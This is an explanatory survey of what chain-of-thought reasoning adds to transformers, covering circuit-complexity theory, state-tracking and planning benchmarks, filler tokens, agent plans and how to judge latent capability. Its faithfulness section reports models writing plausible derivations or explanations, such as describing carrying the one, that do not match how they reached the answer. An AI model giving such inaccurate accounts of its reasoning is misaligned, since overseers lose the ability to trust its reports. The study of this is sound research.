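A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row a model can compute before it writes something. A longer question gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers. Each token the model writes effectively adds another pass through the layers, so if a network with 40 layers writes 100 tokens before its answer, a result can pass through about 4,000 layers in turn. However, only the token goes back to the first layer, so the model has to put the result into words.

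Theorists make this precise by comparing networks with circuits. A circuit is a set of simple gates wired together. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve if they can also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Most of today's language models are transformers. According to nearly all known results covered in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, transformers that answer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰.

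Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) analyzed how much a transformer can work out depending on the number of tokens it writes before its answer, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. In the table, n is the length of the question.

| Tokens written first | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most |
| About n | Also every problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
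| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine can follow a ball under three cups, using one state for each cup.

These results assume that the numbers inside the network have limited precision. The positive results also assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer reads earlier tokens, and a slightly altered way of rescaling numbers between layers. The claim that about n tokens add computational power depends on an unproved conjecture, which most theorists believe, that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹.

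Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar result with networks of even lower precision. In their construction, each written token is the output of one gate, so a transformer that writes T tokens can carry out any circuit with T gates. They also show why very short chains add so little. If each token can only be 0 or 1, ten tokens can form only 1,024 chains. For a question about 1,000 tokens long, a circuit of fixed depth can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. With 100 tokens, the number of possible chains has 31 digits, and the circuit can no longer check them all.

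The theorems cover questions of any length and describe what a transformer could do if its parameters had the right values. They don't show that training finds those values, or how long a question must be before a particular model fails.

### Following a ball under cups

Suppose a ball starts under cup 1 of three, and someone swaps cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 3. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap gets 2, 3, 3, 1, 1. To work out each position, the model needs only the previous position and the current swap, however long the game goes on.

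A model that answers immediately has to combine the swaps inside the network. It could work out that the first two swaps together move a ball from cup 1 to cup 3, and that the next two move a ball from cup 3 to cup 1. Combined, these four swaps return the ball to cup 1, and the last swap leaves it there. Each round of combining pairs halves the number of results left to combine, so eight swaps take three rounds and 1,024 swaps take ten.

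In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on shuffles like this and found that the models learned to combine the shuffles in roughly this way. Some models also computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which is easy to do and rules out half of the possible arrangements. The researchers found no evidence that any model simulated the shuffles one at a time.

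General-purpose models do much worse without written steps. *MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2025) tested models on text descriptions of games with three cups and ten swaps, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Plain prompt (%) | Told to think step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 98.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.2 | 99.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.8 | 77.0 |
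| GPT-4.1-nano | 31.2 | 61.8 |

Adding five solved examples to the plain prompt left the scores at chance. The plain prompt didn't mention reasoning, but the benchmark requires the answer in a fixed format, which probably led the models to give it immediately. So most of GPT-4o's 65-point improvement likely came from written reasoning. That gain also depended on the prompt, because GPT-4o evidently didn't write useful steps until it was told to. The reasoning models in the same test scored 100 percent.

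The theorems don't explain the scores at chance. As Li, Guo and Andreas point out, shuffles of three objects lie within TC⁰, so a network of fixed depth could in principle follow any number of them. The task becomes as hard as anything in NC¹ only with five or more objects. GPT-4o's failure with three cups therefore reflects what it learned in training, and a transformer with other parameters could have succeeded.

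Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, measured where general models stop coping. Four letters sit in four boxes, and the model has to give the final arrangement after between 2 and 24 swaps. With steps, Qwen3-14B solved 99.7 percent of the problems with 24 swaps. Without steps, and with its thinking setting off, it solved 58.3 percent of those with two swaps and 3.9 percent of those with four or more, where guessing gives 4.2 percent. The smallest Qwen3 model managed only 8.7 percent with two swaps, so size helps a little at the start. But none of the models, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters, did better than chance from four swaps on. (Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.2 percent, so far below chance that it presumably failed to give valid answers at all.)

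Networks trained only for such a task get much further. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to combine a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations, a problem at least as hard in theory as tracking five shuffled cups. Without a written chain, a two-layer network could follow about 8 rotations, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. They failed on longer series, as the theory predicts. With a written chain, the four-layer networks solved series of every length up to 128.

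A model's familiarity with a task can matter more than the task's theoretical difficulty. According to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), working out a chess position from a list of moves is in general as hard as following five shuffled objects. Yet when Cohen and Mooney gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten chess moves and the plain prompt, it got 96.1 percent of the squares right, compared with the 74.9 percent it would have scored by repeating the starting position. They note that many leading models have trained on games in this notation and have probably never seen the cup game written out. Ten chess moves also leave most squares unchanged, whereas one mistake about a swap in the cup game can make the model lose track of the ball.

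### Linking facts inside the network

One way to test unwritten reasoning is to ask questions that require combining two everyday facts. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model could first recall France and then Paris. It could also skip France, because "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" appear together so often. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model combined two facts.

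Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which Biran and colleagues looked inside the network and found that early layers identify the linking fact, here France, and later layers use it to find the answer. Many failures occurred because the network identified the linking fact when too few layers remained to use it. Copying that result back into an earlier layer and rerunning the network from there corrected some of these errors. This is fairly direct evidence that a network's depth can limit how much reasoning it does without writing anything down.

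Other experiments in the survey suggest that shortcuts account for many correct answers. Yang and colleagues found that the linking fact appears inside the network when a model combines two facts, but not when it takes a shortcut. Performance fell to nearly a third once they removed the shortcuts. Llama 2 models often recalled the linking fact reliably but then failed to apply it.

Models also use shortcuts in arithmetic. Lin and colleagues found that models doing sums without writing out the steps often treated the order of operations as if it didn't matter, and that performance collapsed when the premises came in random order. Longer chains of reasoning are also harder to learn. According to Yao and colleagues, the amount of training data needed to learn a chain of k facts grows exponentially with k, although presenting easier examples first reduces that amount considerably.

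Anthropic's researchers traced similar processes in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the two results combined to give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the network represented the word "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. So the model had chosen a rhyme several words ahead and written towards it without writing down a plan.

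In these cases the model does reason without writing anything down, but the reasoning takes few steps. Adding two-digit numbers also suits a network well, because it can estimate the total and compute the last digit at the same time.

### Extra tokens with nothing in them

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, add computation before the answer but don't record any results. They did not help LaMDA, Google's 2022 model, with school arithmetic. He et al. explain that filler is a poor substitute for written steps because its content is fixed in advance, so the network can process all the dots together. This allows more parallel work but adds no layers. Filler might therefore help a model check many pairs of numbers at once, but not follow a long series of swaps.

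Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in 2024 that transformers can do some of their computation in filler tokens, though theirs had to be trained for a narrow algorithmic task. As He and colleagues point out, the gains from filler tokens can match those from a real chain of thought only on tasks the network can do in parallel.

They also tested filler on newer models, giving a written version of the rotation problem to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full chain of thought, the largest model solved 62 percent of the problems with four rotations and 29 percent of those with eight. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler of the same length, no model got more than 3 percent right at any length, compared with 1.7 percent for guessing. The models did just as badly on two easier versions that a network of fixed depth could solve in principle, so they had not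 learned the parallel methods that filler could support.

Some recent large models gain a few percentage points from filler on arithmetic-heavy competition problems without any special training, and repeating the question has a similar effect. These gains fit the theory, because much arithmetic can be done in parallel. Since added text can raise scores, a tester who wants to measure performance without reasoning should keep the prompt the same length in every condition.

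### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Higher accuracy when a model writes out steps doesn't prove that it uses them to reach its answer. It might compute the answer internally and write a plausible derivation to match, in which case changing the derivation wouldn't change the answer. The direct test is to alter the written steps, let the model continue from them, and see whether its answer changes.

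Xin did this with the four boxes. Suppose a solution has reached the arrangement A, B, C, D, and the next swap is between boxes 1 and 3. The researcher changes the written arrangement to B, A, C, D. If the model relies on what is written, it continues with C, A, B, D. If it has kept track of the boxes internally, it can return to the correct arrangement, C, B, A, D.

On this task, the written states determine the answer. Qwen3-14B's continuation and final answer followed the altered arrangement in 99.6 percent of cases. Its base model did so in 97.3 percent, so further training explains little of this behavior. No model returned to the correct arrangement in more than 6 percent of cases, even though the original list of swaps was still in the prompt.

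The smallest Qwen3 models followed the change only 16 to 18 percent of the time, but they usually couldn't carry out the remaining swaps from any arrangement, so these low figures aren't evidence of a better internal record. Xin tried to correct for this by counting only problems on which the model's own steps had been right up to the altered point, which raised the figures to 39 and 44 percent. Xin concludes that larger models rely on their steps more even when correctness is equal. But the correction is incomplete. A model that got the first few swaps right may still get the later ones wrong, so much of the remaining difference between small and large models could be due to skill.

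On mathematics problems, a model's answer depends on the text in a more ordinary way. He and colleagues let reasoning models finish their chains, edited the chains, and forced an immediate answer. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), they kept only the first part of each chain.

| Share of the chain kept | Correct answers (%) | Kept part already states the answer (%) |
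|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3 | 15.8 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 38.3 |
| 75% | 60.0 | 68.3 |

The model could rarely answer before its chain had stated the answer. If it had known the answer from the start and hadn't needed the chain, it should have done much better with only a quarter of the text. Shuffling the sentences of a complete chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on every model and test, presumably because the model could still find the sentence with the answer. Shuffling tests how a model reads a finished chain, so this result doesn't show that the model could have written the sentences in any order. Later steps normally need earlier results.

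Shuffling individual tokens was as harmful as deleting the chain, but some of the damage may come from how unlike normal text a scrambled chain is. The truncated chains are more natural, so they are stronger evidence.

Other experiments found that models depend less on their written steps. As Xin reports, Lanham and colleagues cut, corrupted and paraphrased chains in 2023 and found that larger models depended less on them on many tasks. More recently, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal inserted errors into mathematical solutions, and larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones. These results conflict with the box experiment less than they seem to, because a model that can reach the answer another way or recalculate a suspicious line doesn't need every written step to be right, while one that can't follow four swaps internally has to depend on what it wrote.

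Even when the written steps produce the answer, they may not fully explain it. Xin also cites work by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues in which something in the prompt influenced a model's answer but didn't appear in its stated reasoning. Altering one step shows whether that step matters, but it can't reveal an influence that the model never wrote down. A fluent explanation can also describe a different method from the one the network used, as Claude's description of carrying the one did.

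### How far can unwritten reasoning replace text today?

Reasoning models keep some of their mathematical ability without a chain of thought, but not much on hard problems. In a study by He and colleagues, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and Qwen3-32B still solved between 13 and 33 percent of MATH500 when filler replaced the chain, and the largest model did best. Some of that success may come from memorization, since the problems are public and several years old. On AIME, Qwen3-32B solved no problems with an empty chain, whereas it solved more than 80 percent of the 2024 problems with its full chain.

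The larger models solved more of MATH500 without a chain of thought, but the share of problems on which they needed one stayed between 52 and 60 percent. Greater size mainly let them solve additional problems, some with the chain and some without. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in more than size.

A model can also feed results back to itself without turning them into words. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a small transformer that passes hidden vectors (lists of numbers from inside the network) back to itself in place of written tokens. Its task was to multiply the current result by the next number, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. Given 7, 9 and 4, it should compute 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves 14, and then 14 × 4 + 1 = 57, which leaves 7.

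With two or three such steps, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate results in the hidden vectors, and changing those vectors changed the answer. With four or more, they could usually read only the last one or two results. The model could often get the answer without the early numbers because later steps removed their effect on it. For example, if you multiply a result by 10 and divide by 50, the remainder depends only on that result's remainder after division by 5. Dividing by a prime number instead preserves the information unless a step multiplies by zero. When Liang and Pan used a prime, accuracy dropped, and the intermediate results could be read only weakly or not at all.

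Hidden vectors therefore don't automatically give a model the same step-by-step record that text does. This model had only three layers and six hidden steps, and a larger one might do better. But He and colleagues show that any fixed number of hidden steps has the same theoretical limit as a single pass. Longer serial problems need more steps, whether or not the model writes them as words.

For now, models can do without written reasoning on familiar questions that need one or two dependent steps, and on work that a network can do in parallel. This fits the finding that written steps help only a little on questions about facts and common sense but a lot in mathematics. The limit is less certain for the largest current models, because most of the tests with steps removed used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the commercial models that failed with three cups are from 2024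 and 2025. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of smaller and older models dropped sharply after two updates to a situation, while GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 stayed acceptably accurate for longer, particularly with a chain of thought. Newer models may well handle a few more steps internally, but even a larger model will need to write down results if the number of dependent steps keeps growing.

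## Does asking for a plan help more than asking for reasoning?

A plan prompt asks a model to set out a course of action before solving a problem or acting. In direct comparisons, plan prompts do about as well as prompts that ask for reasoning. Most of the gain seems to come from working through the steps, and little from listing them in advance. Plans can help agents, which are models that act in an environment through tools, but much depends on the software that carries out the plan.

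"Planning" can mean several things. A model can outline how to solve a problem, for instance "find the water in each drink, then add the two amounts". It can produce a valid sequence of actions, such as the moves that rearrange a stack of blocks, where each action is possible when its turn comes and the last one reaches the goal. An agent can also replan while acting, by checking what its actions have done and deciding whether to keep its plan or write a new one. Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others, and a model that outlines a calculation correctly can still get the arithmetic wrong.

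### Outlining a solution

Plan-and-Solve is a prompting method from 2023 in which the model is instructed to draw up a plan for a problem and then carry it out. The model also writes out its working, so a good score with this prompt doesn't show that the plan helped. To find out what the plan contributed, a tester has to separate its effect from that of the written working.

Sprague and colleagues had models first write a formal plan, which was a Python program for mathematics problems and a set of logical statements for logic problems. In one problem, Courtney reports that 48 people were present, and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20 percent. The plan might be a short program that sets the reported number to 48 and divides it by 1.2. They then compared three ways of getting from the plan to an answer. The model could state the answer immediately, the model could work through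 the plan step by step, or a separate program could run it, using a Python interpreter for mathematics and an automated theorem prover for logic.

For many models and datasets, writing a plan and then answering immediately brought less than half of the gain over answering directly. Models had to work through the steps to score well, whether or not they wrote a formal plan first. The solver did better still in most settings, even though the researchers counted an unreadable plan as a wrong answer, or as a random guess on multiple-choice questions. Sprague and colleagues conclude that CoT helps mainly with execution, and that it is a poor but universal substitute for a solver.

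These plans were far more complete than the few sentences a plan prompt usually produces. The program for Courtney's problem leaves nothing to decide and only one division to do. If even that adds little until someone does the division, a looser outline probably won't add much either. (A model might find an outline in words easier to follow than one in code, which this experiment didn't test.)

Sprague and colleagues also tried a plan prompt in ordinary language on BiGGen Bench, a benchmark where models write free-form responses. The prompt asked the model to plan its response before giving it. GPT-4o-mini then graded only the response, on a scale from 1 to 5. The share of responses graded 4 or better improved only mildly, even though many of the tasks involve reasoning, mathematics or planning. The researchers suggest that planning in advance may not be enough to bring out a model's reasoning,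 but they say this needs more work.

Asking for a plan should help more when a model can carry out each step but can't identify which steps to take. Several models had this difficulty with the stories about assigning people to jobs and needed a solved example. With a plan prompt, the model has to come up with a method itself, so the prompt can help only if the model already has one.

### Sequences of actions that have to work

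In Blocksworld, a classic test of automated planning, blocks stand in stacks on a table. The model has to rearrange them by moving one block at a time, and it can't pick up a block that has another on top. People find small versions easy. The model's plan is also easy to check, because a program can follow the moves and report the first impossible one.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, used Blocksworld to test whether worked examples teach a model a general procedure. They varied how specific the examples were and how many blocks the model had to stack. The two models they tested, among the best of the time, improved meaningfully only when the examples were very specific to the type of problem. Even then, the gains quickly shrank as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. A model that had learned the procedure should have been able to stack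 a few more blocks. The researchers found similar failures in larger versions of three other tasks from earlier chain-of-thought papers.

This limits what models can learn from worked examples. It also made CoT laborious to use for planning in 2024, since someone had to write correct, specialised examples for each type of problem. But it doesn't show how a general request for a plan compares with one for reasoning.

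*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) made that comparison without worked examples. It used 50 tasks in five settings. Three are standard: Blocksworld, a robot with two grippers that moves balls, and deliveries by truck and aeroplane. The two new settings involve assigning traffic to servers and placing patients in hospital beds. Ten of the tasks have no solution, and the shortest solutions to the others have between 2 and 63 actions.

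Each task has a formal definition, written in the planning language PDDL, that specifies when an action is possible and what it changes. The language model is given only a plain English description. Software then checks the model's actions one by one against the formal definition. A plan that reaches the goal through an impossible action counts as a failure, which a test that checked only the end result could miss.

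The study covers 1,800 attempts. In 1,200 of them, the model had to write the complete list of actions in advance, after one of six kinds of prompt. The direct prompt asked for the list immediately. The CoT prompt first asked the model to think step by step, and a second request asked for the list. The Plan-and-Solve prompt first asked for a sketch of four to ten subgoals without specific actions. The table shows the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved and, in the last column, the average number of tokens per attempt.

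| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 1,500 |
| Chain of thought | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 4,300 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 | 2,900 |
| List the constraints first | 20.0 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 57.5 | 3,000 |
| Draft and revise | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 | 7,100 |
| Search over partial plans | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 32,300 |

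CoT and Plan-and-Solve raised the scores of three models by 5 to 20 points and slightly lowered Flash-Lite's score. Across the four models, direct prompting succeeded in 56 of 160 attempts, CoT in 76 and Plan-and-Solve in 72. So there is no sign here that asking for a plan works better than asking for reasoning, though Plan-and-Solve did nearly as well as CoT with a third fewer tokens. The direct prompt required a list in a fixed format, which left little room for working, so the gains are closer to a measure of the benefit of written reasoning than of the improvement over what the models would write by default.

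None of the gains is statistically significant under the stricter threshold the team used to allow for 20 comparisons (five prompts against the direct prompt in each of four models). To pass it, a prompt would have had to solve at least ten of the 40 tasks that the direct prompt failed, and fail none that the direct prompt solved. CoT came fairly close with GPT-4o, gaining nine tasks and losing one. The study is too small to confirm an effect of 20 points, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that no such effect exists.

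Depending on the prompt, between 46 and 64 percent of the plans for solvable tasks included an impossible action, and these plans made up 89 percent of all failures. The models mostly lost track of the state of the world, as GPT-4o did with the ball under three cups. A list of subgoals such as "clear the red block" and "build the tower" doesn't record what is on top of what after each move, which may be why it didn't prevent most of these mistakes.

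Planning also did not help the models identify impossible tasks. Over the 40 attempts at tasks with no solution, they did so once with Plan-and-Solve, twice with the direct prompt and six times with CoT.

All four models are old by now. The two from OpenAI date from July and August 2024, and Google released the Gemini 2.0 models in late 2024 and early 2025. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without built-in reasoning because the prompting methods were designed for such models, so the figures can't show whether a plan prompt helps a current reasoning model.

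### Does thinking improve every kind of planning?

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with their thinking setting on and off. They used ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions of eight types about planning problems. Some questions concern a single step or a given plan, such as which facts change after an action or where a proposed plan first goes wrong. Others concern everything that could ever happen from the starting position, such as whether some action can never become possible.

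To find out whether one ability lies behind all of these questions, Huang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the probability is 50 percent. The form that gave the best balance of fit and simplicity had two abilities and two difficulties:

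p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

The chances of getting each part right multiply, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90 percent chance on the first part of a question and a 10 percent chance on the second has a 9 percent chance overall. Perfecting the first part would raise that to only 10 percent.

Based on which questions depend on each ability, the researchers call θ₁ operational reasoning (checking actions and their immediate effects) and θ₂ structural enumeration (working out what is reachable across the whole problem). Larger models and models with thinking on had higher θ₁ but not higher θ₂. In a pooled estimate across the models, thinking raised θ₁ by 1.81 and lowered θ₂ by 0.39. However, some of the questions that depend on θ₂ are so hard that every model scored near zero on them, which makes an improvement in θ₂ harder to detect.

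Qwen3.5-27B, one of the larger models in the study, scored 47.8 percent on a sample of 800 questions with thinking off and 62.0 percent with it on. The examples in the prompt also changed from bare answers to worked solutions, so the thinking setting may not account for the whole 14-point gain. When the model worked as an agent, with files to track its search, it scored 53.6 percent, a smaller improvement than with plain thinking.

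Huang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to consider reachability, necessary intermediate facts and the whole path to the goal. This is close to a plan prompt written by an expert. On the questions about the whole problem, most Qwen models scored higher with this prompt than with an ordinary CoT prompt, but all three Gemma 4 models scored lower. The smaller Granite 3.3 model gained 7.2 points and the larger one lost 2.3. These mixed results suggest that telling a model what to think about doesn't ensure that it can do so.

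In another experiment, Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9 percent with CoT on questions about which facts can ever become true. Its score rose to 70.0 percent when the researchers gave it a complete, verified account of what was reachable. When it had to write a program for a computer to work this out, its score fell to 35.4 percent, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly.

That last result seems to contradict Sprague and colleagues, who found that running a program worked better than CoT. The results probably differ because a school arithmetic problem is easy to translate into Python and a planning problem is not. A solver prevents execution errors, but it doesn't correct a model's mistakes in describing the problem. Huang and colleagues tested only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may be better at describing the problem.

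### Giving an agent a plan

An agent can see the results of its actions, so it doesn't have to get everything right in advance. Many agents use ReAct, in which the model writes its reasoning, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. In the remaining 600 attempts in the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the same four models used ReAct or one of two variants of it. The models had to request the task description through tools, and an impossible action ended the attempt.

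The ReAct agents scored below even the direct prompt with every model. GPT-4o fell from 57.5 to 40.0 percent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 45.0 to 32.5 percent. In principle, the agents could have done at least as well as the models that planned in advance, because they could have gathered all the information in four requests, then written a complete plan and carried it out. They checked the current state before only 7 percent of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. The researchers suspect that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan.

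If that is right, telling an agent to plan first should help. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this with three more recent models in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*. The agent either used plain ReAct or first wrote a plan, which stayed in its prompt while it used ReAct. In other conditions, software enforced the plan. One version made the agent follow the plan without revising it. Another, the hierarchical version, split the task into subgoals and gave each to a separate worker.

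The tasks come from ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation), SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), and WebArena and Mind2Web (using websites). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Tasks | Model | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Fixed plan, enforced | Subgoals, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 84.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 71.4 |
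| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 60.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4-26B | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 53.7 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 39.5 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4-26B | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 37.8 |
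| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6-35B | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4-26B | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 8.3 |

ReAct normally includes reasoning before each action, so comparing the "No plan" and "Plan in the prompt" columns shows roughly what a plan adds to reasoning. Including the plan raised the score in six of the twelve rows and lowered it in the other six, and the average change was less than one point.

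One possible reason is that the agents often didn't follow their plans. A program checked whether each agent had carried out its planned steps in order, with other actions allowed in between. On ALFWorld, SWE-bench and Mind2Web, between 12 and 45 percent of runs passed this check, depending on the model. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, and none with more than ten.

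This measure is rough. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the program's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35, so even people find it hard to tell whether an agent has followed its plan. Departing from a plan can also be sensible, such as when the agent finds the object it needs sooner than expected.

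Enforcing a fixed plan had mixed effects. On ALFWorld, it helped Gemma a great deal but had almost no effect on Qwen, and on WebArena it lowered DeepSeek's score by ten points. The hierarchical version beat the plan in the prompt in eleven of the twelve rows, sometimes by a wide margin. But besides keeping the agent to its plan, the hierarchical version divides the task between workers, which may explain much of the gain.

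In Oota and colleagues' headline result on ALFWorld, DeepSeek's score rises even higher, from 48 to 92 percent. The software used for this result writes several plans, carries out each one and has a judge pick the best run. Making several attempts would raise the score even without better planning, so the hierarchical version's 84 percent is a fairer comparison.

Plan quality barely predicted success on ALFWorld. Another model graded the plans from 0 to 3, and the grades' correlations with success were at most 0.18. DeepSeek's plans for ordinary ReAct averaged 2.84, as high as any in the comparison, yet its agent completed only 48 percent of the tasks. Nearly all the grades were high, however, which makes a strong correlation harder to find.

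OpenAI and Anthropic's advice to leave most of the steps to the model is about plans that developers write, whereas the agents here wrote their own. The advice is still compatible with these results, because in both cases the model doesn't seem to need a list of steps in its prompt.

### How often should an agent plan?

A plan can become outdated as an agent acts, so an agent also has to decide when to write a new one. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat this as a comparison of benefits and costs. The benefit of planning at a given moment is the average improvement in future reward from replacing the old plan:

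A_plan = E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)]

V is the reward the agent can expect if it continues with a given plan, and E is the average over the new plans it might write. The cost has three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The first two are the cost of the extra text and of the delay. C_noise is the harm from changing course too often, which the researchers describe as

C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q)

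where k is a constant, f is how often the agent plans, and Q is the average quality of its plans, from 0 to 1. An agent should plan when A_plan is greater than C_plan. Suppose that the quality is 0.6. An agent that plans at every step then has a noise cost of 0.4k, and one that plans at every fourth step has a cost of 0.1k. Perfect plans would have no such cost, however often the agent wrote them. The agent never calculates any of this. The formulas only explain why planning more often could make it worse.

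The researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft where the player gathers materials and makes tools. They ran 100 games with each schedule.

| When the agent planned | Average reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Compared with never planning, planning every four steps raised the reward by about 10 percent and used 20 times as much text. Planning at every step used 69 times as much text and brought almost no benefit. In a second game, where the agent had to find its way through a partly hidden network, planning at every step also led to the most backtracking. That fits the idea that the agent kept changing its plan, although agents also backtracked a lot when they never planned.

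This experiment can't separate the effect of planning from that of reasoning. The agent that never planned had to output only a single action, while the planning prompt allowed the plan to include reasoning about how to solve the task. Part of the gain may therefore come from reasoning before acting rather than from planning. An agent that reasoned every four steps without writing a plan would have been a useful comparison.

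Paglieri and colleagues say that planning at an intermediate frequency works best for each task, but their additional tests fit this pattern less clearly. Llama-3.1-8B got sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, did worse in the network game when it planned often than when it planned rarely or never, perhaps because the game was too easy to need plans. In Crafter, constant planning hurt Gemini partly because it mixed up the marker for a plan with the markers it normally uses for thinking. A plan prompt can therefore interfere with the format a model learned in training, whether or not planning itself is useful.

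The obvious solution is to let the agent decide when to plan, but prompting alone didn't achieve this. When told to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan either at every step or never. Training worked better. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 1,024 games that the larger Llama had played with plans at various intervals. They trained one copy on both the plans and the actions, and another on the actions alone. They then trained both copies in the game with reinforcement learning.

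| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Reward without plans | Reward when free to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

The small model did worse when it was free to plan but had no examples to imitate. Once it had examples, it did slightly better than the much larger Llama had done on its best planning schedule, and it wrote 85 percent less text. It could also follow plans that people wrote, and with them it collected a diamond after about 20 attempts, which no agent had done without human help.

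In another experiment, the researchers penalized the agent for every token of its plans. It then planned less often and wrote shorter plans, but its reward hardly changed. The researchers suggest that a well-trained agent no longer needs to write down much of its planning because it has learned what to do in the situations that arise in the game.

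## When does a low score show that a model lacks an ability?

It is reasonable to conclude from a low score that a model lacks an ability when several strong methods of eliciting the ability have failed, when theory rules the task out, or when the model still fails after fine-tuning that should have been enough. A single test measures only how well the model performs under that test's conditions, and the same model might do better with another prompt, more attempts or a little training.

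### Latent capability as a maximum

Let E be a stated set of elicitations, for example five prompts, two temperatures and at most 2,000 tokens per response. A model's latent capability on a task is its best score over that set, with its weights fixed:

L(E) = the maximum of score(e) over all e in E

The score from any one method in the set is a lower bound on L(E), because L(E) is the maximum of those scores. Adding methods to the set can raise L(E) but never lower it. For Model A in the invented example, L(E) is 78 percent if the set contains only the three conditions tested, and it might be higher if the set also includes a majority vote over ten responses. A claim about what a model "can" do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which methods are in the set.

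The bound holds only if the scores are accurate. A tester who tries 50 prompts on 100 problems and reports the best score has partly selected for luck, and should retest the best prompt on new problems.

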